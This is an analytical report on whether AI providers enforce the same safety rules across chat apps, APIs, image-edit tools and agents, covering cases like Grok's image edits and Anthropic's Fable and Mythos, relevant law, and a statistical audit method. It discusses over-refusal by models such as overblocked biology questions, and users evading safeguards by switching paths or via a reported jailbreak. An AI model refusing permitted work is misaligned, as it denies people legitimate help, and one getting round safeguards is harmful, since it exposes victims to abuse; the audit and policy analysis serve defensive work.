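OpenAI has measured how one such set of instructions, its confirmation policy, affects agents. The policy tells an agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests without the policy and 8.0% with it. The figures for Astra were 3.4% and 3.0%. An agent path that lacked the policy would therefore have been much riskier with Sol but only slightly riskier with Astra, whose training already covered most of what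 the policy does. The policy protects users from an agent's mistakes but does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a manager who wants her employees' therapy records will approve the lookup when the agent asks.

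## Should every path be equally strict?

A provider that measured these differences might not want to remove them. A hospital's records system, a homework app and a public chat window may run on the same model, and an answer that suits one can be wrong for another. Whether a difference is acceptable depends partly on what the provider is trying to keep equal.

### Equal rules, equal refusals or equal harm

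Parity of rules means the provider forbids the same things on every path. Parity of refusal rates means the same request is equally likely to be refused on every path. Parity of expected harm means the requests allowed on each path carry about the same risk, given how likely they are to break a rule and how much damage they would do.

Suppose a provider forbids sexualized images of real people who have not agreed to them. The rule covers a text-to-image function, where users can only describe a person, and an edit function, where they can upload a photograph. On both paths, a classifier estimates the probability p that a request breaks the rule. Allowing a forbidden request does harm H, and blocking a permitted one does harm C. The provider should block a request when the expected harm of allowing it, p × H, is greater than the expected harm of blocking it, (1 − p) × C, which is true whenever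 p is above C / (C + H).

A picture made from a description may only loosely resemble anyone, so if C is 1, H might be 9, which puts the threshold at 10%. An edited photograph shows a recognizable person, perhaps a classmate of the user, so H might be 49, which lowers the threshold to 2%. If the classifier rates a request for a beach scene at 5%, the product would allow it as a text prompt but refuse it as a photo edit.

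The provider has kept the same rule on both paths but given up equal refusal rates to make the risk roughly equal. The riskiest request that gets through has an expected harm of about 0.9 on the text path (10% of 9) and 0.98 on the edit path (2% of 49). With a 10% threshold on both, the edit path's figure would be 4.9. With the lower threshold, the edit function also refuses more people with harmless photographs. If the classifier's estimates are accurate, the rule allows 19 of every 20 requests rated at 5%, but the edit function refuses them all.

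Nobody can measure these harms this exactly, and a provider that wanted a looser filter could justify it by choosing a low H. But the example shows why equal refusal rates are a poor goal in themselves. A tester who only counted refusals would report an enforcement gap here, although the provider had a good reason for the stricter threshold.

### The case for exceptions

The same formula can justify a looser path. An uploaded photograph raises H, whereas knowing something about the user changes p. Suppose the threshold for exploit code is 2%. If 5% of the members of the public who ask for it intend an attack, but only 0.5% of the verified security staff who ask do, the provider should refuse the public and answer the staff.

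Developers often know things about their users that the provider does not. A company that sells software to hospitals can be fairly sure that its users are clinicians, because the hospitals issue the accounts. A doctor treating an overdose needs a frank answer about the danger to the patient, and a model that offers a crisis line instead fails both doctor and patient. Similarly, a researcher testing a hate-speech filter needs hateful sentences to run through it.

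In some subjects, it is hard to tell a request's purpose from its wording. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives two examples. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". It therefore launched the model with safeguards that passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model, and accepted many false positives.

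In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, with fewer interruptions for people trying to understand symptoms or lab results. The figure combines all of Anthropic's product surfaces, so it doesn't show whether each path loosened by the same amount. It also doesn't show how many remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

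Better classifiers can reduce the conflict between specialists and the general public, but they may not remove it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an update on a program that gives defenders of important software early access to powerful models, describes making cybersecurity safeguards "both strong and precise enough" as a major challenge. Vetting supplies information that the request lacks. Without that information, a single rule has to be either loose enough to help attackers or strict enough to obstruct defenders.

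### One model, released twice

Anthropic applied this reasoning to Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, two versions of the same model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programs. Both versions cost the same per token, so customers don't pay extra for looser safeguards. By contrast, X's January paywall on Grok's replies required only payment.

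The exception also applies mainly to the verified user rather than a path. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved users can get access through paid Claude plans, the developer console, linked cloud accounts and other companies' platforms. An unverified person gains nothing by switching between these. The path still matters for the most sensitive work, because only two of the program's three tiers are available on other companies' platforms. Anthropic also states that its usage policy still applies in full after approval.

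In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security blogger Helton describes being blocked in Claude Code. The error message at least explained that an exception existed and linked to the verification program where users could request it. Helton applied and received approval for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days later. One approval doesn't show how many legitimate applicants Anthropic turns away, though, and the program excludes people on the free plan, who might include volunteers maintaining small open-source projects. Anthropic separately promises $35 million in credits for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

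The larger weakness is that Fable's users already have access to the same model, and only the safeguards limit what they can do with it. A jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls earlier in 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that both models returned on July 1 and that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. At a 1% failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless Anthropic noticed the attempts and closed the account. The reported block rate is also weak evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has reported yet.

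### The case against exceptions

People determined to get a forbidden result will look for the path most likely to provide it. If three paths let through 1%, 2% and 30% of harmful requests, the average is 11%, but the relevant rate for a determined user is 30%. Tightening the first two paths would barely affect that person.

Defenders of different settings can answer that most people are less persistent. Opening an API account usually takes a payment method and some technical skill, and it leaves a record, so a strict app still protects someone who is curious or distressed and might not want the answer an hour later.

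That answer is weaker when other companies build on the API, because their users need neither the account nor the skill. A teenager using a homework app may get the API's behavior without having chosen it. The argument that developers know their users holds for the hospital supplier, but a developer who puts a free companion app in an app store may know as little about its users as the model's provider does.

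A filter strict enough for the companion app could make the hospital's software useless, so one setting for all developers isn't a good solution either. A provider could instead keep the stricter setting on by default and loosen it for developers who explain who their users are. Microsoft's approval process for turning off Azure's main filters comes close to this. A strict default would make more work for the hospital supplier, but the teenager would still have the stricter filter if the app's developer never changed the settings.

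Critics also object that these differences are unfair. If a chat app gives guarded replies while the API gives full ones, people who can program get more information than people who can't, and those who can't may not know what is missing. The evidence for a general pattern is mixed, since the human judges in *Dual Standards* saw little difference. There is better evidence that users find the rules hard to follow. Lan Gao and colleagues studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. They found that companies often scattered their guidance across terms of service, FAQs and support pages, according to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science. Users reported that identical requests got different results, apparently depending on luck or on the account. People who post about moderation often have a complaint, so the posts can't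 show how common this is.

Gao's team recommended that companies unify and clarify their policies. Providers may have good reason to withhold a classifier's scores, but not to hide that two paths have different safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the difference between Fable and Mythos without explaining how to defeat Fable's classifiers.

### Does over-refusal correct itself?

If a provider made every path as strict as its strictest, it would spread that path's over-refusal to everyone. Steel and colleagues worry less about this than about harmful answers. They argue that users leave a product that refuses too much for one that doesn't, so competition largely corrects the problem. No similar pressure corrects harmful answers, because the person harmed is rarely a lost customer and often nobody else hears about the harm.

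The biology fallbacks fit the first half of this argument. Users complained, the over-blocking became a running joke, and Anthropic loosened the safeguards about two months after launch. But those users were vocal, and many probably had a rival product to turn to. A provider may never learn why someone quietly stopped using its product, like the Reddit user in Gao's study who described being afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings "and then just not using it".

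Some over-refusals also do the kind of harm that safeguards are meant to prevent. A person with suicidal thoughts who gets no useful advice, or someone who can't blur a stranger's face before sharing a picture, is no more likely to complain than the victims Steel and colleagues have in mind, so competition is a weak remedy. Parity also doesn't require the strictest setting everywhere. When an app and an API differ, the provider can check which one handles the request well, and sometimes that will be the looser one.

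### A test for a defensible difference

These arguments suggest that a difference in strictness between paths is defensible if the provider chose it deliberately, published it and based it on who uses each path and for what, and if determined users can't avoid the stricter safeguards by switching paths. Publication addresses the complaint about hidden filtering, because developers can compensate for a missing safeguard if they know about it. The difference should depend on users and purposes because the case for exceptions assumes that a path attracts different people or allows different harms.

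The stricter threshold for photographs can meet the last condition even though anyone may use the text function. A user who switches to text won't get an edited picture of a classmate, but might get a convincing picture of a film star, because the model may already have learned what the star looks like. For famous people, the provider would need the stricter threshold on both paths.

The table applies the test to three real cases.

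| Condition | Fable and Mythos | Claude's answers about suicide, app and API | Grok after January 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Yes | Unknown | Unclear for the standalone service |
| Published | Yes | Only in part: the apps use system prompts that the API lacks | X named the paths it covered but did not mention the standalone service |
| Tied to users and purposes | Yes, to verified work in cybersecurity or biomedicine | No stated link | No stated link |
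| Closed to people who switch routes | Yes, while Fable's safeguards hold | No, a developer account is enough | No, the app and website remained open |

Fable and Mythos pass, as long as Anthropic keeps Fable's safeguards strong enough to separate the two. The difference between Claude's API and its app doesn't pass on current evidence. In the suicide study, Claude often gave direct answers to very-high-risk questions through the API but never in the app. Anthropic may have a good reason, since some developers serve clinicians or researchers, but it has not published one for those questions. Even a published reason would not be enough by itself, because the same API also serves developers whose users are neither clinicians nor researchers.

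Grok's case is worse because the looser path offered nearly the same thing as the restricted one. Someone who could no longer get the reply account to undress a person in a photograph could upload the same photograph to the website instead. X did not publish a reason for leaving that route open or a date for closing it.

A provider could reasonably relax the last two conditions where little harm can follow. For example, OpenAI's looser image setting for developers isn't tied to a particular purpose, but it mainly affects age-inappropriate material. It would be excessive to put every company that makes software for illustrators through the same checks as a laboratory studying pathogens.

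### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and Canada's Bill C-34 both deal with AI products that people can reach in several ways, but neither contains a general rule that a request must get the same answer on every path.

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets some duties for models and others for systems, the products that companies build around models. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. For the most powerful models, the provider must also carry out adversarial testing and reduce systemic risks, roughly those that could cause serious harm on a large scale. The duties for systems depend on their use. The Act bans some uses, sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, and generally requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI.

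The Act places separate duties on models, and these apply however people reach the model. Steel and colleagues leave them out when they describe the Act as regulating the deployed system and treating the model as one component of it. A provider that guarded against help with biological weapons in its app but not on its API would struggle to argue that it had dealt with the risk. A single photograph altered to undress someone is much less likely to count as a systemic risk, so the model duties would do less to close a gap like Grok's. The duty to explain a model's limitations could reasonably include telling developers which safeguards the API lacks, but the Act does not list safeguards for each path.

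Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is not yet law. The government introduced it on June 10, 2026, and the House of Commons debated it in October. By December 5, the House heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (howardalaw, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). Much of the argument has been about banning social media accounts for children under 16 rather than about chatbots. Geist (2026) points out in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill also leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations and relies on a Digital Safety Commission that does not exist yet. A Conservative member of Parliament told the House that the government expected the regulator to need 12 to 18 months or more to start work.

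The definition of a chatbot service in *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would probably exclude a bare API. The service must be available on a website or through an application that is publicly accessible in Canada, converse in a human-like way, and be capable of simulating a lasting relationship with the user. An app that a developer builds on the API could meet this definition, but a simple image editor would not. The duties fall on whoever operates the service, and Mehta (2026) argues in *Who controls the chatbot?* that who this is depends on how the service is built. The newsletter post *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* (arcanistzed) argues that the definition doesn't clearly cover an AI system that a child talks to through a plush toy.

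Even an app that meets the definition would have duties only if it had enough users, a number the government has yet to set, or if the government designated it a significant risk. Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* summarizes the main duties as reducing the risk of harmful content, responding to crises and reducing harmful behavior by the chatbot. If someone expressed suicidal thoughts, a regulated service would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the person to a crisis service with human staff. A small app running the same model might have no such obligation. The bill could therefore improve protection on the largest paths while making it more uneven between paths.

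The bill also gives chatbot users less explicit protection against over-refusal. For social media, it states that the duty to reduce exposure to harmful content doesn't require measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression. The chatbot duty has no such clause, although the Commission would have to consider freedom of expression when making regulations. Operators would have a strong incentive to be cautious, since administrative penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*.

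The bill's reporting rules could help address differences between paths. Each regulated chatbot service would need its own digital safety plan, including the operator's assessment of how well its safety measures work. The plan's listed contents do not include a comparison with the operator's API or other products, but regulations could add to the list. The regulator would then see more than the public, because operators could leave trade secrets and confidential technical information out of the published version.

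## How could a lab audit whether its rules hold on every path?

A lab knows which rules it meant to apply on each path, which model answered a request and which checks ran, while outside testers have to guess. It can also switch off one check to measure how much that check contributes. To test whether a rule holds equally on every path, it would send equivalent requests down each one and count how often each path enforces the rule.

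### Listing the paths

A lab can find the paths into its product by listing all the software that has called its model servers in the past month. This is more reliable than checking the app's menus, and it should turn up routes nobody remembers to test, such as an old API address that the company stopped advertising but never shut down, or an edit function that one team built as a separate service.

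The lab's server logs won't show what happens when a reseller runs the model on its own computers, so the lab may have to open an account there and test the service as a customer would. Once a lab has published a model for download, it can't list all the places where people run it. It can only test the model without outside safeguards and tell developers which ones they will need to add.

Two interfaces with similar names may also be separate paths. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared how four models protected users through the API and in two interface conditions, one of them by voice. In thirty responses through the API, no model gave a protective response that the study calls safety confirmation, but all four gave it in at least one interface condition. GPT's interface responses came from Work, a task-oriented version of ChatGPT, so the study couldn't show how standard chat would have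 behaved. A lab's list of paths should include both Work and standard chat.

### Turning a rule into a test

Testers can't apply a rule such as "no fake endorsements" consistently until they know what breaks it. A testable version might forbid any content that shows a real person recommending a product they have not recommended. The lab then has to define a failure for each path. In chat, a failure would be a reply that contains a fake endorsement in its text or picture. For an edit function, it would be a finished picture that shows one. For an agent, it would be a tool call that tries to publish one, even if another check blocks the call.

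Some rules require a response instead of forbidding one. For example, a provider might want its model to suggest professional help to someone in distress. A test that counts only refusals would miss a failure to do so. Kirgis and colleagues reported that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API.

Next, the lab writes matched requests for each path. Chat and the API can receive identical text. An edit function needs a photograph and an instruction, so the lab has to match the picture the user wants instead of the wording. Lee and colleagues did this in *UniSAFE* by turning each description of a forbidden image into several tasks.

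Every forbidden request also needs a harmless control that resembles it. If the forbidden request is for an advertisement in which a famous footballer recommends an energy drink, the control could be a request for the same advertisement with an invented footballer. A path that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "footballer" or to advertising in general, so it isn't enforcing the rule well.

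### Sending, recording and grading

Testers should use ordinary accounts, because staff accounts may have different settings. They should send each matched request to every path at about the same time, so that an update can't affect only some of the paths. They should also repeat each request, since the same model can refuse once and comply the next time.

The lab has to decide in advance how to score repeated attempts at the same request. If a path refuses a request 90% of the time, it has about a 99% chance of refusing at least three of five attempts, but only a 59% chance of refusing all five. Requiring all five refusals is the better measure for rules that determined people will try to get around. Under either measure, the five attempts count as one request in the comparison, because the lab learns little from them about how the path would handle a different request.

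For each response, the lab should record the exact model version, the system prompt, the account type, the country and every check that ran. The product name isn't enough, because a different model may have answered. Anthropic openly sends some of Fable's requests to another model, while xAI says in the document accompanying Grok 4.5 that it never silently falls back to other models. In both cases, a log can confirm which model answered.

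The settings around the model matter too. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes an audit that compared ChatGPT's website with the matching API model, each with web search on and off. These four conditions let the researchers see whether a difference came with the path, with search or with both together. They did not try to match the system prompts, because they wanted to test each path as people use it. A lab could start the same way to find out what users experience, then change one layer at a time to find the cause of any differences.

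A product may also respond differently to clean test accounts than to real ones. Wang et al. (2025), a paper discussed in the Stanford comparison, showed that personalization can make ChatGPT and Gemini answer real users differently from a plain call to the model with the same prompt. A lab could therefore include some test accounts with a saved history, provided it creates that history for the test rather than using a customer's.

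The people or models that grade the responses should not know which path produced them. The lab can remove formatting, buttons and product names, but graders may still guess the path from a response's length. In *Dual Standards*, ChatGPT's app replies were about twice as long as its API replies. Random grading errors also make a small real gap between paths harder to detect. If graders mislabel 3% of responses at random, about 12 of 200 pairs will seem to show a difference between two paths that behave identically, though these false differences should fall about equally in both directions.

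If a lab tried 200 forbidden requests and 200 controls five times each on seven paths, it would collect 14,000 responses. At the price Cartagena and Teixeira paid for their agent tests, the computing would cost around $100. Pictures and videos would cost more, and having people check the grades would add to the cost.

### An invented example

Suppose a lab sends the same 200 requests for fake endorsements to its chat app and its API. All of them break the lab's rules, so both should refuse all 200, but the chat app refuses 190 and the API refuses 170.

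| | API refuses | API allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat refuses | 166 | 24 | 190 |
| Chat allows | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Chat refused 95% of the 200 requests and the API refused 85%, a gap of 10 percentage points. Of these requests, 172 had the same outcome on both paths, so the gap comes entirely from the other 28. Chat alone refused 24 of those and the API alone refused 4, which gives (24 − 4) / 200, or 10 percentage points.

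McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain this. If the two paths were equally strict, each of the 28 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. On average, chat alone would refuse 14. The variance of the number of heads in n fair tosses is n/4, which is 7 here. The test squares the distance from the expected number and divides by the variance:

(24 − 14)² / 7 = 100 / 7 ≈ 14.3

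The general formula is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number refused only by chat and c is the number refused only by the API. Here it gives 20² / 28, which is also about 14.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur about once in 5,600 sets of 28 fair coin tosses, so the lab can be confident that the paths differ. The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15 points.

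The lab's engineers would learn more from the 24 requests. They might find in the logs that chat's input classifier blocked 15 of them, while the API ran the same classifier at a looser setting. Chat's system prompt might account for another six, and the results for the other three might vary from one attempt to the next on both paths. The lab could then check whether it had published the looser setting as a declared difference, and decide whether developers need another way to cover the six cases.

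The four requests that only the API refused also matter, because someone who tries both paths can succeed with any request that either one allows. The combined failure rate is 34 of the 200 requests, or 17%, which is higher than chat's 5% or the API's 15%. Lowering the API's failure rate to match chat's would not remove this problem if the two still failed on different requests.

The controls affect which remedy the lab should choose. Suppose chat also refuses 30 of the 200 harmless requests and the API refuses 10. Chat is then 10 points stricter on both kinds of request, so copying its settings to the API would block more legitimate work as well as more fake endorsements. If only one in 100 of the API's advertising requests were forbidden, the change would stop 10 more forbidden requests in every 10,000 and block 990 more harmless ones. It would probably block fewer harmless requests in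 practice, because the controls resemble forbidden requests more closely than most advertising does. Still, the lab should look for a more accurate classifier before it tightens the existing one.

### When the audit finds no gap

A smaller audit could miss the same gap. Suppose the lab sends only 40 requests. Chat refuses five that the API answers, and the API refuses one that chat answers. The gap is still 10 points, but McNemar's statistic is 16/6, or about 2.7, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance. The lab could truthfully report that it found no significant difference, but the confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the API could be much weaker than chat.

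To support a claim of parity, the lab has to decide before testing how large a gap it would tolerate. It then needs enough requests for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. With a limit of 3 points, and two paths that disagree on 14% of requests as in the larger example, it would need about 600 requests even if the disagreements split evenly. A stricter limit takes many more, because halving the width of the interval requires four times as many.

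A path can refuse every forbidden request in a test and still fail sometimes in use. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of refusing all 300 requests in a test, so a rate just under 1% is still plausible after a perfect result. A service that receives a million forbidden requests a year could therefore pass this test and still fulfill nearly 10,000 of them. By the "rule of three," the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the lab would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

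The rule assumes the trials are independent and resemble what real users send. Three hundred versions of the same ten sentences provide much weaker evidence. Requests the engineers have already used to adjust the filter do too, which is a good reason to keep some of the test set secret from them.

Testing many paths can produce false alarms. Seven paths form 21 pairs, so testing ten rules on each pair takes 210 comparisons. Even if no paths differed, about 10 of those comparisons would appear significant at the usual 5% level. The lab can make fewer comparisons by testing each path only against a single reference path, and it should retest any surprising result with new requests before changing the product.

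### Testing chains of edits

Testing single requests misses problems that arise when a user edits a picture, extends it into a video and then remixes the video. If a product has six operations and a user can apply them in any order, with repeats, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible chains of three and 1,296 chains of four. Running 200 requests through every chain of three would take 43,200 tests, even if each test were run only once.

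The lab can test a smaller set of chains that still covers every pair of operations. With six operations, 36 well-chosen chains of three, out of a possible 216, include each pair once in the first and second places, once in the second and third, and once in the first and third. These tests will find a failure that occurs whenever a remix follows an edit, but could miss one that needs three particular operations in a particular order. For the most serious rules, the lab may want to run all 216.

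Each chain should usually start with material that the product allows. Graders should see the original material and the instructions, and judge the final result under the same rule as a direct request for it. Some chains should instead start with restricted material, such as a clip marked as showing a minor, to test whether the restriction still applies after later steps. The lab should also record the result of every step, because a filter that blocks the final step may hide an earlier step that should have been blocked.

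### Retesting

Any launch or patch can invalidate these results. After xAI restricted Grok's reply account, a quick test of the other paths would have shown which ones still fulfilled the same requests. A new model can be stricter than its predecessor on one subject and looser on another, as Google's new Gemini model was during the McGill audit. A lab could run a small set of requests on every path before each release, and the full set every few months or after a major change.

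The lab also has to decide who runs the audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers audits of the model, the system around it and the company's governance. A test for parity involves all three, because a gap may come from a weak refusal, a missing filter or a launch process that didn't include checking whether the new path had a filter. The team that built the filters will have to help explain the results, but it shouldn't be the only team assessing them.

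### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to put a single enforcement point beside the model and route every path through it. New features would then get the checks automatically, and a patch would reach every path at once. This is the closest an AI product can come to complete mediation. However, a mistake or outage at the enforcement point would also affect every path at once. Each path would still have to supply the user's age, the source of an uploaded picture and any approved exception. If any of this information were missing, the system could apply the stricter rule until it arrived.

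A shared enforcement point would also be hard to extend to resellers. The lab could require it by contract, but a cloud company might not accept a check that sends its customers' data back to the lab. The cloud company could instead run the lab's filter on its own computers, but then both companies would have to keep their versions up to date.

Checking the output on every path catches problems that appear only in the finished result. It also takes more computing, slows replies and adds mistakes. If an output filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures, someone making three edits in a row has about a 3% chance of having at least one blocked. For an agent, the check has to cover tool calls before they run, which delays every step of the task.

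A label can carry restrictions from a piece of content to anything made from it. For a video, the label might record that a minor appears in it, that the people shown agreed to one advertisement, and which version of the rules applied when the product approved it. When a user combines two clips, the result should inherit the restrictions of both. A label stored inside the file can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file. The provider could keep the label on its own servers and recognize the content when someone uploads it again, but it would then have to store information about people's pictures. It would also need a way to correct a wrong label in every copy that inherited it.

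The last remedy concerns what happens when a check breaks. If a classifier doesn't respond in time, the system can let the request through or refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing, under another of their eight principles, fail-safe defaults, which bases access on explicit permission. If the classifier fails 0.1% of the time, refusing by default would make the product unavailable for about 43 minutes a month.

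A lab might accept that for pictures of real people but not for a request to shorten an email. It could limit the rule to riskier subjects or switch to a simpler backup filter. In a conversation about suicide, a blank error message could do harm, so the system should show a crisis line number even when it can't generate a reply.

These remedies work best together. For example, an output check would miss a consent limit unless a label recorded what the person had agreed to. If a lab could make only one change at first, it could sensibly start with the path that had the largest gap for the most serious rule, then test again before moving on.

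### Obstacles for outside auditors

An outside auditor can follow much of the same procedure but will have trouble with several steps. A provider may mistake software that submits hundreds of questions through a consumer app for spam and block it. Steel and colleagues ran into account locks when they tested Meta AI. If an auditor can send only 40 requests through an app before losing access, they may not be able to tell even a 10-point gap from chance.

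A provider's terms of service may forbid automated use of the app or attempts to get around its safeguards, and an audit can involve both. An auditor who breaks the terms risks losing the account or being sued. Written permission from the provider would remove most of that risk. The provider should still apply its abuse monitoring to the auditor's accounts, because that monitoring is one of the safeguards the auditor wants to test.

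The law limits some tests as well. Requesting intimate images without consent is now an offense in Britain, so testers there would need volunteers who had agreed to the use of their photographs. Outsiders may have no lawful way to test for child sexual abuse material and would depend on evidence from the lab or the authorities.

Hidden model changes are harder to control for. An auditor can send the same small set of requests at the beginning and end of the test, and treat the results with caution if the answers shift. This check can reveal a change, but not whether it was in the model, a filter or a system prompt. A provider could solve much of this by showing the exact model version with each reply in its app.

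Auditors with access to internal logs could answer most of these questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including internal systems, staff and documents. The paper notes that outside evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. It also reports that the chief executives of leading AI companies have recently committed to hosting embedded assessments.

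The paper recommends starting with how companies monitor and restrict the agents they use internally, and with the alignment of their models. Neither covers comparing a chat app with an API or an edit button, but an evaluator with that kind of access could check which filters each path calls, if the agreement with the company allowed it.

### Does any lab publish results by path?

xAI has done so at least once. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), published in August of that year, reports separately how often Grok 4 answered harmful requests through the API and on the web. That was four months before the image-editing scandal. The comparison named only those two paths, so it could not have revealed a problem with the reply account on X.

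xAI's later *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) divides the results differently, with separate columns for what appear to be the thinking and non-thinking versions of the model. The thinking version answered 7% of harmful chat requests and the non-thinking version answered 5%. On the agent tasks in AgentHarm, the rates were 14% and 4%. The thinking version did worse as an agent than in chat, but the tasks were different, so this isn't a matched comparison of paths. The card lists the input filter's results in a separate table, which helps distinguish the filter from the model but doesn't establish where the filter runs.

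xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) again describes chat and agent refusals separately. xAI's *Grok 4.6 model card* states that, unless otherwise noted, the results come from the final version of the model that the company deployed. This is useful because it rules out a difference between the tested model and the released one. It doesn't tell a developer whether the API has the same protection as the website.

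OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about their safeguards than they did a few years ago, including some results for particular products. But the system cards and safety reports described in earlier sections don't compare refusal rates for the same forbidden requests across chat, the API, an edit function and an agent. A lab could publish a table of these rates without revealing the requests. The table would need to include the model version, number of trials and results for harmless control requests for each path.

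### Would the White House audits cover this?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the Grok business, have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Audit results will probably not be ready by the end of the year.

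The commitments come from an accord that the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outsider to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

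The reference to deployment could allow an audit of entry paths. If a company blocked dangerous biology questions in its app but answered them through its API, an auditor could reasonably conclude that its controls were not working. Fake endorsements and sexualized edits of photographs are further from the listed risks. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the December meeting that set the dates, quotes the White House on models that access systems in unexpected ways, but doesn't mention differences between apps, APIs or editing tools.

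Resellers are also likely to be left out. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both resell other companies' models. An auditor hired by OpenAI or Anthropic could test those services as a customer, but would need the cloud companies' cooperation to examine their filters.

Companies also have a lot of freedom in choosing the auditor and the scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires. She warns that customers could mistake a favorable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Her company sells AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter requirements, but her point about scope applies here because an auditor could test the model thoroughly through one interface and never open the edit function.

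Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government has not announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By the next deadline, January 31, 2027, the companies are due to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. They could use those standards to require a test of every entry path, and ask the auditor to check a sample of the results. As of early December, none of the published commitments required them to do so.
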